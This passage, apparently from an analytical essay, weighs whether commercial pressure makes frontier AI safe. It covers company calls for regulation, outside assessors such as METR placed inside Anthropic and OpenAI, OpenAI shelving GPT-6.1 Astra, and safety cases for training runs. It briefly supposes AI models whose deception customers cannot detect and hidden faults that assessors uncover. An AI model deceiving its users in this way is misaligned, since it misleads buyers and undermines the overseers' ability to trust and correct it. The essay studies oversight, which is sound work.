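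Parts of the proposals don't fit this explanation well. A compulsory wait before using a stronger model in research would set the leader back most, because its competitors could use the time to catch up. Amodei's law would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training. Still, companies can sincerely want a rule that also benefits them, and their employees may own shares. If Sacks is right, the requests are weak evidence about whether competition makes AI unsafe, but they don't support the forecast either, because they would show companies pursuing profit by weakening the competition that is supposed to discipline them.

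### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can reveal hidden faults without waiting for a law. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access much like that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. These terms are a clear improvement on those of METR's October review. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

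The arrangement could raise *d* in the repeat-purchase condition. A customer who cannot detect deception can still read that METR found it, just as riders can learn about robotaxi crashes from public reports. Assessors can also study models before release, which customers cannot do. Anthropic's fourth security incident was discovered because METR needed transcripts, so an outsider's request was useful even before anyone had analysed the data.

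But an assessor creates commercial pressure only if buyers or investors respond to bad news. METR published its criticism six days before Anthropic filed to sell shares, and the sale raised a record sum. METR's agreement that the risk was low may have reassured investors, or they may not have read the review. The comparison with banks is also incomplete, because bank examiners have legal authority, whereas a developer that grants access voluntarily can refuse to renew it.

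The assessors will also have to work without mature methods, whereas the turbojets LeCun cites became safe in an industry whose engineers could agree on what a safe engine was. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a large reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI would like this documentation to reach the standard of aviation or nuclear power, but admits that this is difficult because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

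The Demand test does not support the forecast here, because buyers cannot prefer a quality they cannot detect. OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence for the forecast on the Correction and Sufficiency tests, though the company's motive is uncertain and it was already under legal pressure. On the Reach test, companies have looked for hidden faults and delayed products because of them, but METR's doubts and the companies' own requests for limits suggest that commercial pressure will not be enough for much more capable systems.
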